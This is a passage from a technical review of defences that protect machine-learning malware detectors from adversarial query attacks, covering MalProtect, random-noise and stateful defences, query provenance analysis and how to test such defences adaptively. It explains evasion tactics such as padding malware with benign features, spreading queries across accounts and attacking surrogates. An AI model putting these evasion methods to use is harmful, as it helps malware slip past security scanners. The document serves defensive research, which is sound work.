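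| 4A | Autoencoder's reconstruction error | Largest error on a training file |
| 4B | Autoencoder's reconstruction error | Mean plus three standard deviations for stored queries |

Each score is the relative difference between the measurement and its reference value,

S = (measurement − reference) / reference,

except that the first indicator reverses the sign, because a small distance is the suspicious result. The autoencoder learned to rebuild the feature lists of legitimate files, so a large error suggests an unusual combination of features.

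An invented example shows why distance is not enough. Suppose the average training file has 50 features, and two such files share 20 and differ in 60. An attacker submits a malicious program with 45 features, then submits it again with 54 harmless ones added. The two versions differ in 54 features, almost as many as two unrelated files, so the first indicator is only (60 − 54)/60 = 0.1. But they still share all 45 original features, so the second indicator is (45 − 20)/20 = 1.25. The attacker can't easily lower the second indicator, because the program needs many of those features to work. Indicator 3A is also high, at (99 − 50)/50 = 0.98.

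A small model then uses the six scores to decide whether an attack is in progress. Rashid and Such tried logistic regression, which adds up weighted scores, and a neural network. They trained both on more than 1,000 simulated situations with and without an attack. If the model detects an attack, the service returns "malicious" without using the malware detector. An attacker therefore can't easily tell whether the detector or the stateful defence rejected the file.

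MalProtect doesn't need the detector's weights, but its designers used the detector's training data to compute the reference values and train the autoencoder. An operator without that data could probably use another large collection of similar files.

### Results against query attacks

Rashid and Such used balanced samples of about 31,600 Android apps from AndroZoo, 39,400 Windows programs from SLEIPNIR and 11,100 older Android apps from DREBIN. They ran attacks with about 230 malicious files from each collection. The detectors already had some protection, such as adversarial training, voting or random choice among models.

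The black-box attacker saw only verdicts and added randomly chosen features from benign programs. Without a stateful defence, this attack evaded detection more than 70% of the time on average, and every time against some detectors. With earlier stateful defences, it evaded detection more than 60% of the time in most cases. With MalProtect, it evaded detection at most about 18% of the time. MalProtect detected the attack after about 5 queries on AndroZoo, 7 on SLEIPNIR and 2 on DREBIN.

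A better-informed attacker had the training data and started by adding the features most common in benign programs. The table shows average evasion rates for this attack. "Distance only" flags a query that differs from a stored one in fewer than ten features. PRADA, a method designed to detect model extraction, raises an alarm when the distances between queries stop following a bell curve.

| Dataset | No stateful defence | Distance only | PRADA | Chen and colleagues' defence | MalProtect |
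|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| SLEIPNIR | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| DREBIN | 91% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 6% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first gives peak values and the last gives the result for the better of MalProtect's two versions, but the differences are large. The highest evasion rate against MalProtect in any of these tests was about 20%.

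However, the comparison may be unfair to the earlier defences. The tests used Chen and colleagues' defence without the trained network that recognises disguised copies, because that network was made for images. In the original experiments, the network detected strongly disguised queries four to eight times as often as a direct comparison of pixels. The distance-only defence represented methods like Blacklight but did not use their fingerprints. The results show that a simple distance check is too weak for malware, but a similarity measure designed for programs might do much better.

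Rashid and Such also measured how much each indicator influenced the decision. Indicator 4A had the most influence on every dataset, and the two similarity indicators had less. This is surprising for a stateful defence, since 4A compares a file only with the training data and would give the same score if the record were empty. Much of MalProtect's protection may therefore come from recognising individual files as unusual, rather than from detecting a sequence of related queries. A test with only 4A and 3A would show how much the record adds.

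Rashid and Such again altered lists of features rather than working programs, and allowed only changes that seemed feasible. They cite earlier work in which more than 60% of adversarial examples made this way ran as expected, so some of the evasions would probably fail in practice.

### False alarms and the cost of a record

According to Rashid and Such, MalProtect's false positive rate stayed close to that of the detector alone on all three datasets, while PRADA flagged a large share of benign files on nearly all of them. They plot these rates without giving exact figures, and each test used only a little over 1,000 queries, at most 45% of them benign. A few hundred benign files are too few to tell whether a defence adds one false alarm in 1,000, let alone one in 100,000, the rate Kaspersky allowed for its network.

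The test also drew unrelated files from a collection, whereas a real scanning service receives many similar ones. Thousands of customers may submit the same installer on the day of its release, and a developer may scan a new build every hour. The service can handle exact duplicates easily by reusing its first verdict. New builds of the same program are harder to handle because, like an attacker's versions, they share most of their features. An attacker might also submit slightly altered copies of a legitimate program to make the service reject the next genuine version.

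*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) raises the same concern about images from security cameras, where successive pictures are naturally alike. It also describes a different sign of attack, a series of queries where the classifier's two most likely answers are almost equally probable. In a malware service, this would be a run of files scoring just above and below the threshold. A series of ordinary software builds would seldom produce such a run, so this check could reduce false alarms, although it requires scores.

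A longer record catches slower attacks but takes more time to search. MalProtect took up to 0.6 seconds to compare a file with 10,000 stored queries, and the time grows in proportion to the size of the record. For a service that receives a million files a day, 10,000 queries cover about 15 minutes. If an attacker waits longer than that between attempts, the record will contain none of the earlier ones, and 100 attempts would take about a day. To cover a full day, MalProtect would have to search a million queries, which would take 40 to 60 seconds per file on the same equipment. Rashid and Such acknowledge this weakness but consider such an attack less practical, partly because the attacker would need to know the size of the record. Blacklight's fingerprints are better suited to long records because the service can look up matching values directly.

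Storage is unlikely to be the main limit. MalProtect's reported storage use is 0.08 megabytes for 10,000 queries, or eight bytes per query. That is too little to record which of 10,000 or more features a program has, so the figure must leave something out. But even an uncompressed record of those queries would take only about 74 megabytes for the largest feature list.

### An attacker who knew about MalProtect

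Rashid and Such also tested an adaptive attacker with complete knowledge of MalProtect. This attacker made smaller changes and removed some features at each step to make its queries look more ordinary and less alike. The test covered only the two Android collections, because attackers could not remove features in the Windows one. The detector behind MalProtect was an adversarially trained neural network.

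The attack did not evade MalProtect significantly more often than the earlier attacks had. In some cases it did worse as the attacker removed more features, probably because some of those features were harmless ones that had been helping the file evade detection. The same attack evaded the three older defences 62% to 73% of the time on average.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The attacker knew how MalProtect computes every score, yet added and removed features according to fixed rules instead of searching for changes that would keep all the scores low. Some of the attacks on MalPurifier had the same weakness.

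### Adding random noise to each query

A service can also make its answers less useful to an attacker without keeping a record. Random Noise Defense, an image defence that *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* cites, adds fresh random noise to each input before the model classifies it. Unlike smoothing, it uses only one noisy copy per query and gives no certificate.

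The noise interferes with the calculation that lets an attacker estimate a gradient from pairs of queries. Suppose the attacker compares the loss ℓ at an image x with the loss after a step of length μ in direction u. The service adds noise of length ν in random directions v₁ and v₂. If the changes are small and g is the true gradient, the attacker measures

[ℓ(x + μu + νv₁) − ℓ(x + νv₂)] / μ ≈ g·u + (ν/μ) g·(v₁ − v₂).

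The first term is the slope the attacker wants, and the second is error. For random directions, the average square of the error is 2(ν/μ)² times that of the slope. This factor is 2 when the noise is as long as the step and 200 when it is ten times as long. The ratio ν/μ therefore matters more than the amount of noise by itself.

Both sides can influence this ratio. The attacker can take larger steps, but the slope over a long step may differ a lot from the slope at x. The attacker can also average repeated measurements, but reducing the error factor from 200 to 1 takes 200 pairs of queries instead of one. The defender can add more noise, but this eventually makes the model misclassify ordinary images.

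A program is much harder to treat this way, because neither the defender nor the attacker can change a byte or a function call slightly. With a static detector, the defender could instead blank out random bytes or features, but an attacker may add thousands of harmless features in one step. If the defender blanks out 10% of the program, about 90% of the added content remains and probably has most of its effect. To match such large steps, the defender would have to blank out so much that an ordinary detector would fail on benign files too.

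Random noise, like choosing a model at random, may let an attacker get a different verdict by submitting the same file again. The service can prevent this by computing the noise from the file's hash, so that identical files always get the same noise. The attacker could still change one unimportant byte and get new noise. A stateful defence would help here, because it detects repeated attempts with nearly identical files.

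### Detection rates and false positives

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that a stateful defence based on distance can't choose its detection rate and false positive rate independently. In the simplest version of their argument, a service flags a query if it lies within a distance τ of a stored one. Let M be the average distance between two ordinary queries, and α the probability that two ordinary queries lie within τ of each other.

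An average distance of M means that at most a share M/τ of ordinary pairs can be further apart than τ (this is Markov's inequality). So 1 − α ≤ M/τ, and the threshold τ can be at most M/(1 − α). If an attacker changes a stored query by an amount r, the service flags the new version for its closeness to the old one only if r ≤ τ. Therefore

detection rate ≤ P( r ≤ M/(1 − α) ).

The general version also lets the service compare computed features, such as the output of a neural network. This multiplies M by a factor that depends on how unevenly those features stretch distances.

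This limit allows nearly perfect detection of image attacks even when α is close to zero, because the steps are far smaller than the distance between two ordinary photographs. It is much stricter for malware. In the invented example above, where M was 60 features, a service using distance alone would have to treat at least half of all pairs of ordinary files as suspiciously close to detect a step of 120 features. This may partly explain why the older defences did badly in the MalProtect tests, and why counting shared features is useful. Two versions of a program can be far apart and still have an unusually large number of features in common.

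The effect of α is also larger than it looks, because α applies to a single pair of files and the service compares each new file with every file in its record. If one ordinary pair in a million triggers the check, a service with 10,000 recorded queries raises false alarms on about 1% of files.

Hooda and colleagues tested the trade-off on Blacklight and PIHA, another image defence based on fingerprints. A looser threshold always caught more attack queries and caused more false positives, and larger attack steps were harder to detect. But larger steps gave the attacker a less useful estimate of the gradient, so evading detection this way weakened the attack. This effect probably protects malware detectors less, since the attacks on MalProtect added features from benign programs and didn't estimate a gradient.

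### Looking at a whole series of queries

Later work found image defences of this kind vulnerable to adaptive attackers. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that one attack succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. It proposes a defence that judges how a whole group of queries fits together, rather than how close one query is to another.

Their system connects each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a minimum. An attack builds a large connected group because each of its queries derives from earlier ones, while ordinary queries mostly remain separate or form small groups. The system adds up the similarities within each group, so many moderately similar queries count as much as a few very similar ones. A statistical test then finds groups with unusually high totals, and a neural network checks whether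 their structure resembles that of an attack.

The same kind of attack succeeded 4% of the time on average against this system. The false positive rate was 0.04% in tests where 1% of the queries came from attackers. On frames from videos of people, which are similar to one another, the system flagged 0.23% of ordinary queries, while Blacklight flagged 32% and PIHA 24%. This result suggests that the system might also cope better with successive builds of a program. The adaptive attack received the system's decisions at every step, but it was designed for the earlier defences, so an attack aimed at the structure of the groups might do better.

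Looking at whole groups takes longer. The system needed about 20 queries on average to detect an ordinary attack, compared with about five for Blacklight. The delay matters little when an attack takes thousands of queries, but the highest success rate against the system, 20%, came from an attack that sometimes needed fewer than ten. Attacks on malware detectors are often short too, and MalProtect usually had to respond within seven queries. Li and colleagues tested their method only on images, so it is unclear whether it would be fast enough for malware. A false positive rate of 0.04% would also mean 400 false alarms per million benign files, 40 times as many as Kaspersky allows.

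Some newer work protects the scores instead of analysing the queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes adding a component to existing models that is meant to withstand adaptive attackers who use scores. A malware detection service can avoid score-based attacks more simply by returning only labels, as many already do. But the attacks in the MalProtect tests used only labels, so withholding scores is not enough.

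### Attacks that don't appear in the record

An attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a surrogate model may send the service only the finished file, leaving no series of similar queries to detect. Building the surrogate may take queries, but they can be ordinary, unrelated files. Chen and colleagues say their defence can't detect such attacks. They recommend combining stateful detection with adversarial training against transferred examples, as does Blacklight. Adversarial training requires retraining the model, so an outside defender would need another kind of protection, such as a second detector that can block files by itself.

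MalProtect can catch some transferred examples because several of its indicators also judge individual files. In tests where these examples made up 10% to 90% of the queries, its accuracy and F1 score stayed above 90%. But the examples came from attacks designed for other kinds of data, and Rashid and Such had to undo any changes that would have broken the program. They suggest that this made the examples easier to detect.

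Attacks spread over many accounts defeat any defence that keeps a separate record for each user. A record shared across accounts solves this within one service, and query provenance analysis still detected about 95% of attack queries when four attacks ran at once. But an attacker can divide the queries among several services that use the same detector, or run some of them on a purchased copy. Each service would then receive only a few queries, perhaps too few to show a pattern. Services could exchange fingerprints without sharing customers' files, but they would have to use the same secret value in the hash, and any participant that leaked it would help attackers predict the fingerprints.

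## How should such a defence be tested?

Many of the defences described so far did well against attacks that weren't designed to get around them, and several were tested against only weak adaptive attacks. In image recognition, researchers have repeatedly broken published defences that looked strong in their designers' own tests. Malware defenders can learn from those cases, but they also have to deal with programs that must run, malware that changes and users who won't tolerate many false alarms.

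### Attacks designed for one defence

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences. In 2017 almost nobody tested defences adaptively, using attacks tailored to each defence, but by 2020 nearly every designer did. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen, and most gave no real protection against tailored attacks.

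The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Designers often took an attack that had broken an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own. Some of their attacks also had the wrong goal, so even a perfect search could have failed. The adaptive attacker in the MalProtect tests had a similar problem, because it didn't try to keep the defence's scores low.

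A defence that survives its designers' own attack may still fail against someone else's. *Dashed Line Defense*, for example, modifies a standard attack so that it sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end. The paper's defence held up about as well as the best earlier one, but somebody else might have found a better attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a stricter standard from computer security, where a defence counts as robust only if the strongest human attackers, with large computing budgets, can't reliably evade it.

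AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well agents break defences on their own. The best group of agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises and 37% of real-world ones. The models tested included Claude Opus 4, which is several versions old, so current agents may do better. An agent could run a first test with little human effort, but a skilled person still needs to attack any defence that survives.

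### Why hiding gradients is not robustness

Many attacks follow a gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless, even if the detector is just as easy to fool as before.

Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a score of 0.90, each harmless string added to the file lowers the score by 0.01, and scores below 0.50 count as benign. The attacker needs 41 strings. Now suppose a defence rounds the number of added strings down to the nearest ten before scoring. Adding a single string no longer changes the score, so an attack that tests one string at a time fails. The defence stops the attack used in the test, but a better attacker can still evade the detector by adding 50 strings, which lowers the score to 0.40 and takes only nine more strings than before.

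Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this effect in seven of nine image defences at one conference. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They describe three causes, and external defences can have any of them:

- The defence includes a step such as rounding, which has no useful slope.
- It changes the input at random, so the slope differs each time.
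- It cleans the input through a long chain of calculations, in which the slope shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

A tester can often work around all three. If a cleaning step D changes its input only a little, the tester can run D as usual but ignore it when calculating the gradient:

∇ₓ f(D(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), where z = D(x).

This is slightly wrong at each step but usually good enough over many steps. For randomised defences, the tester averages the gradient over many draws.

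Athalye and colleagues also list results that should make a tester suspicious:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still sometimes fails.

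MalPurifier's results on Drebin are similarly suspicious, since most of the adaptive attacks did not change the detection rate at all. The last sign is less reliable for malware, because a malicious program must still work after it is modified, whereas an attacker who may change every pixel can turn any picture into another. A monotonic detector can also legitimately withstand any amount of added content.

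### Nine image defences under black-box attack

A defence that hides its gradients may look strong in a white-box test and still fail against an attacker who never uses them. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) therefore tested nine recent image defences against black-box attackers. The adaptive attacker had some or all of the training images and asked the defended system to label them. It then trained a surrogate on those labels and attacked the surrogate.

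They measured each defence by its improvement,

A = D − V,

where D is the share of adversarial examples that the defended system classifies correctly, and V is the share that an undefended one does. Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points against the strongest attacker. The exceptions varied with the data, and only one defence, Buffer Zones, passed 25 points on both CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing. It combines several classifiers, each with its own secret alteration of the input, and flags any image on which they disagree. One version improved accuracy under attack by 66.7 points on CIFAR-10, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 17.

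Only three of the nine defences leave the trained classifier unchanged, as an external defence must. The table shows their improvement against one strong attack.

| Defence | What it does | CIFAR-10 | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the image | About zero | 8.8 points |
| Feature Distillation | Applies a special form of JPEG compression | About zero or worse, except 13.8 points against the strongest attacker | Worse than no defence |
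| The Odds are Odd | Adds noise and checks how the scores change | 19.3 points | 2.3 points |

These results are a reason for caution about input cleaning, although they are old and concern small images. Mahmood and colleagues also left out both adversarial training and attacks that refine an image query by query. Such attacks are a major threat to online malware scanners.

Improvement is a useful measure because it doesn't count attacks that would have failed without the defence. But it can't exceed 1 − V, so a weak attack makes every defence look unhelpful. A tester should report D and V as well as the improvement.

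### What if both sides adapt?

In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) studied image attacks that use only labels and improve with each query. They distinguish adapted attacks, which have a way around the defence but use fixed settings, from self-adaptive attacks, which also learn by trial and error which settings work best against the system's responses.

They applied this to BAGS, an attack that searches partly at random, and to HSJA, which estimates a gradient near the boundary between two labels. They also built a stateful defence that learns how similar a query must be to a known attack query before the system gives a false answer. The table shows success rates on 100 CIFAR-10 tests with up to 5,000 queries each.

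| Situation | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 5% | 100% |
| No defence, attack learns | 100% | 100% |
| Blacklight, standard attack | 0% | 15% |
| Blacklight, attack learns | 98% | 78% |
| New defence learns, standard attack | 0% | 0% |
| New defence fixed, attack learns | 30% | 2% |
| Attack fixed, new defence learns | 0% | 0% |
| Both learn, best result for the attacker | 5% | 23% |
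| Both learn, best result for the defender | 0% | 1% |

Anyone who tested Blacklight with the standard version of BAGS would have thought it perfect. The results against the new defence depend heavily on whether the attacker or the defender learned last, so a success rate means little unless the tester says which side could adapt to the other. The last two rows describe the same set-up and differ only in which outcome Tsingenopoulos and colleagues chose to report.

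They suggest malware detection as future work, but their defence would need changes. It misleads the attacker by returning the second most likely label. A malware detector has only two labels, so the defence would return "benign" for a file it recognises as malicious. A malware service could safely mislead an attacker only by labelling benign files malicious.

### Two demands and no agreed measure

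In their 2021 survey of security applications, Rosenberg and colleagues say that a defence should resist adaptive attackers and work against all attacks, not only the ones its designer prepared for.

On the first demand, they point out that researchers have already broken feature squeezing, the image defence that resembles sequence squeezing, and report similar results for Defense-GAN, the image version of Defense Sequence-GAN. They also suggest an attack on their own ensembles that read different parts of a trace. The attacker could spread changes over the whole trace instead of stopping as soon as the verdict changes.

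They call a defence that meets the second demand "attack-agnostic", but use the term in two ways. In one place it means that the designer needs no examples of an attack to build the defence, and in another that the defence works against every attack. The first property is easy to check, but it doesn't imply the second. Sequence squeezing needs no attack examples, yet the adaptive attacker got past it 61% of the time.

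Checking the second meaning would require a measure of attack strength. Image researchers use the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this suits malware, where some changes are much harder to make than others. Gimenez and colleagues note that ready-made tools can add sections to a program, but removing certain imported functions requires the source code, which someone who rents malware may not have. A megabyte of added text may therefore be a weaker attack than one removed import, but a measure that counts bytes, like the one Ponte and colleagues use in EXE-Bench, would rate it as stronger.

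Nobody has a numerical measure of this difficulty, so researchers rely on experts' opinions. So a tester can't say that a defence resists all attacks up to a given strength, only that it resisted the attacks tested. A partial remedy is to build the defence using some kinds of alteration and test it on others. Without such a test, McFadden and colleagues' detectors would have looked excellent even when trained on only half of the alterations.

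### Do the altered files still work?

If an alteration breaks a malicious program, getting it past the detector is not a successful attack. A dynamic detector may be correct to classify the broken file as benign, because the file crashes before doing any harm. Counting such files as successful attacks exaggerates the threat and can misleadingly make one defence look better than another.

*DroidBreaker* (2026) reviews how researchers check that an altered Android app still works. Many only confirm that the app installs, often by hand and on a small sample. This misses crashes and changes in behaviour that appear only when the app runs. Others launch the app to see whether it crashes, which is better but doesn't show that it still does everything the original did.

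A program may behave differently from one run to the next, which makes it harder to compare the original with the altered version. *Tarallo* (2025) therefore ran each original and altered program five times in an isolated environment. If two runs of the original differ from each other as much as they differ from a run of the altered version, the difference between versions is not evidence that the alteration broke anything.

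### Time order and the share of malware

A random split of files into training and test sets lets a detector learn from malware newer than the files it is tested on, which can't happen in use. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed that this mistake and an unrealistic share of malware in the data commonly inflate results. They tested three Android detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. Published F1 scores had reached 0.99 at the time.

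The share of files that are malicious affects how many of a detector's alarms are correct, even when the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and flags 1% of benign files. If half of the files are malicious, about 99% of its alarms are correct. At the 10% share that McFadden and colleagues use as realistic for Android, 91% are correct. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, only 8% of the alarms are correct.

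The files used to build an external defence also have to be older than the test files, because a squeezing threshold, a normaliser's settings and an autoencoder all depend on them. The defence should be tested on more than one later period. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the same work, found that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even when retrained.

### What a tenth of a percentage point costs

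In the 2019 comparison, sequence squeezing raised the false positive rate from 0.89% to 0.99%. On a million benign files, false alarms would rise from 8,900 to 9,900. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each, the extra 1,000 would take about 167 hours.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many attacks there are. Suppose the same million files include 100 adversarial examples that the detector would miss. Squeezing would catch about 87 of them if they came from white-box attackers unaware of the defence, with 11 or 12 extra false alarms for each one caught. If the attackers were adaptive, it would catch about 39, with about 26 extra false alarms for each. If the files included only one adversarial example, the company would investigate 1,000 extra alarms to catch at most one attack.

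The figure of 0.1 points is uncertain because it comes from only about three of the roughly 3,000 benign files in the test. Products with strict limits on false alarms need far larger tests. If a defence causes no extra alarms on n benign files, the tester can be 95% confident that its true rate of extra alarms is below about 3/n. Showing that it adds fewer than one alarm per 100,000 benign files therefore takes about 300,000 such files with no extra alarms.

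An outside defender has an advantage over most researchers because it can test the defence on the kind of traffic the defence will face. A company can run the defence silently on its own traffic for a few weeks and record the files on which the defence and the product give different verdicts. Only those files need a closer look.

### Testing without the weights

The defender can't run a white-box attack on a closed detector f, but knows the external component R completely. One option is to build R around a surrogate f̂, attack R(f̂) with full knowledge, and submit the resulting samples to the real system R(f). The defender can train the surrogate on f's outputs, much as the attacker did in *Beware the Black-Box*.

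The examples may fail against R(f) only because the surrogate is a poor imitation, so the defender should also submit them to f without the defence as a control. Suppose 300 of 500 examples fool f and 60 fool R(f). The defence then seems to help, at least against transferred attacks. If only 15 fool f, the defender learns almost nothing about the defence. Any example that fools R(f) proves a weakness, but if none do, it may only mean that a better surrogate was needed.

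If the defender can query the detector often, query attacks can test the defence without a surrogate, but the result depends on the query budget. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, an attack had to produce images within a distance of 3 from the originals to count as successful. Against an undefended classifier, standard HSJA images were still 3.42 away on average after 1,000 queries, but only 0.41 away after 5,000. A tester who stopped at 1,000 could have thought the classifier fairly safe.

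A query budget can take a long time to run on a slow detector. Testing 200 files with 500 queries each takes 100,000 queries, or about 22 minutes of computing at MalConv's speed. If every query has to go through an emulator that takes 8.1 seconds, as in OBELISK, the same test takes more than nine days on one machine.

A vendor could make the test much stronger without revealing its model. The defender could send the vendor the external component, and the vendor could attack the component and model together, using the model's gradients, and return only the results. A smaller request would be for a test copy of the product that returns scores and doesn't update itself during the test. The defender should ask permission before testing, since the vendor might otherwise mistake the test for an attack, or spoil later tests by adding the altered files to its training data. Rosenberg and colleagues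 compare this kind of testing to penetration testing, in which a company pays people to try to break into its systems. Hiring someone who had no part in building the defence would also reduce the risk of testing it too gently.

### A short test protocol

A useful test report for an external defence should contain the following:

1. Access: what the defender needs to build the defence and to run it (verdicts, labels, scores, training data or weights), and how many queries each takes. Without this, a customer could easily mistake a defence like MalPurifier for something they can use.
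2. The attacker's knowledge: separate results for an attacker who is unaware of the defence, one who knows it, and one who also knows the detector or has a good surrogate. OBELISK's four levels are an example. The report should include the query budget and say which side adapted last, because both can change the result completely.
3. Alterations: a list of the kinds used to build the defence and the kinds kept back for testing, with only working files counted as evasions. This is the nearest available check on attacks that nobody has seen yet.
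4. Results without the defence: the same altered files, and ordinary malware, judged by the detector alone. A cleaning step can turn a correct malicious verdict into a benign one, which a test on adversarial examples may miss. If the tester compares several defences only on malware that all of them normally catch, as Li and colleagues did, the set will contain mostly easy files.
5. False positives: extra alarms per million benign files, and the number of benign files tested. A percentage rounded to one decimal place can hide hundreds of alarms.
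6. Delay: the average and the slowest time per file on the kind of machine that will run the defence. Users wait for the verdict, and an attacker could send slow files on purpose to overload the system.
7. Behaviour over time: results for several periods after the newest file used to build the defence, and again after each update of the detector. Malware changes, and so does the product behind the defence.

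False positives and delay are the easiest to measure and need no attacks, so it makes sense to test them first. A defence that fails either test isn't worth the weeks of work that a serious adaptive attack can take.
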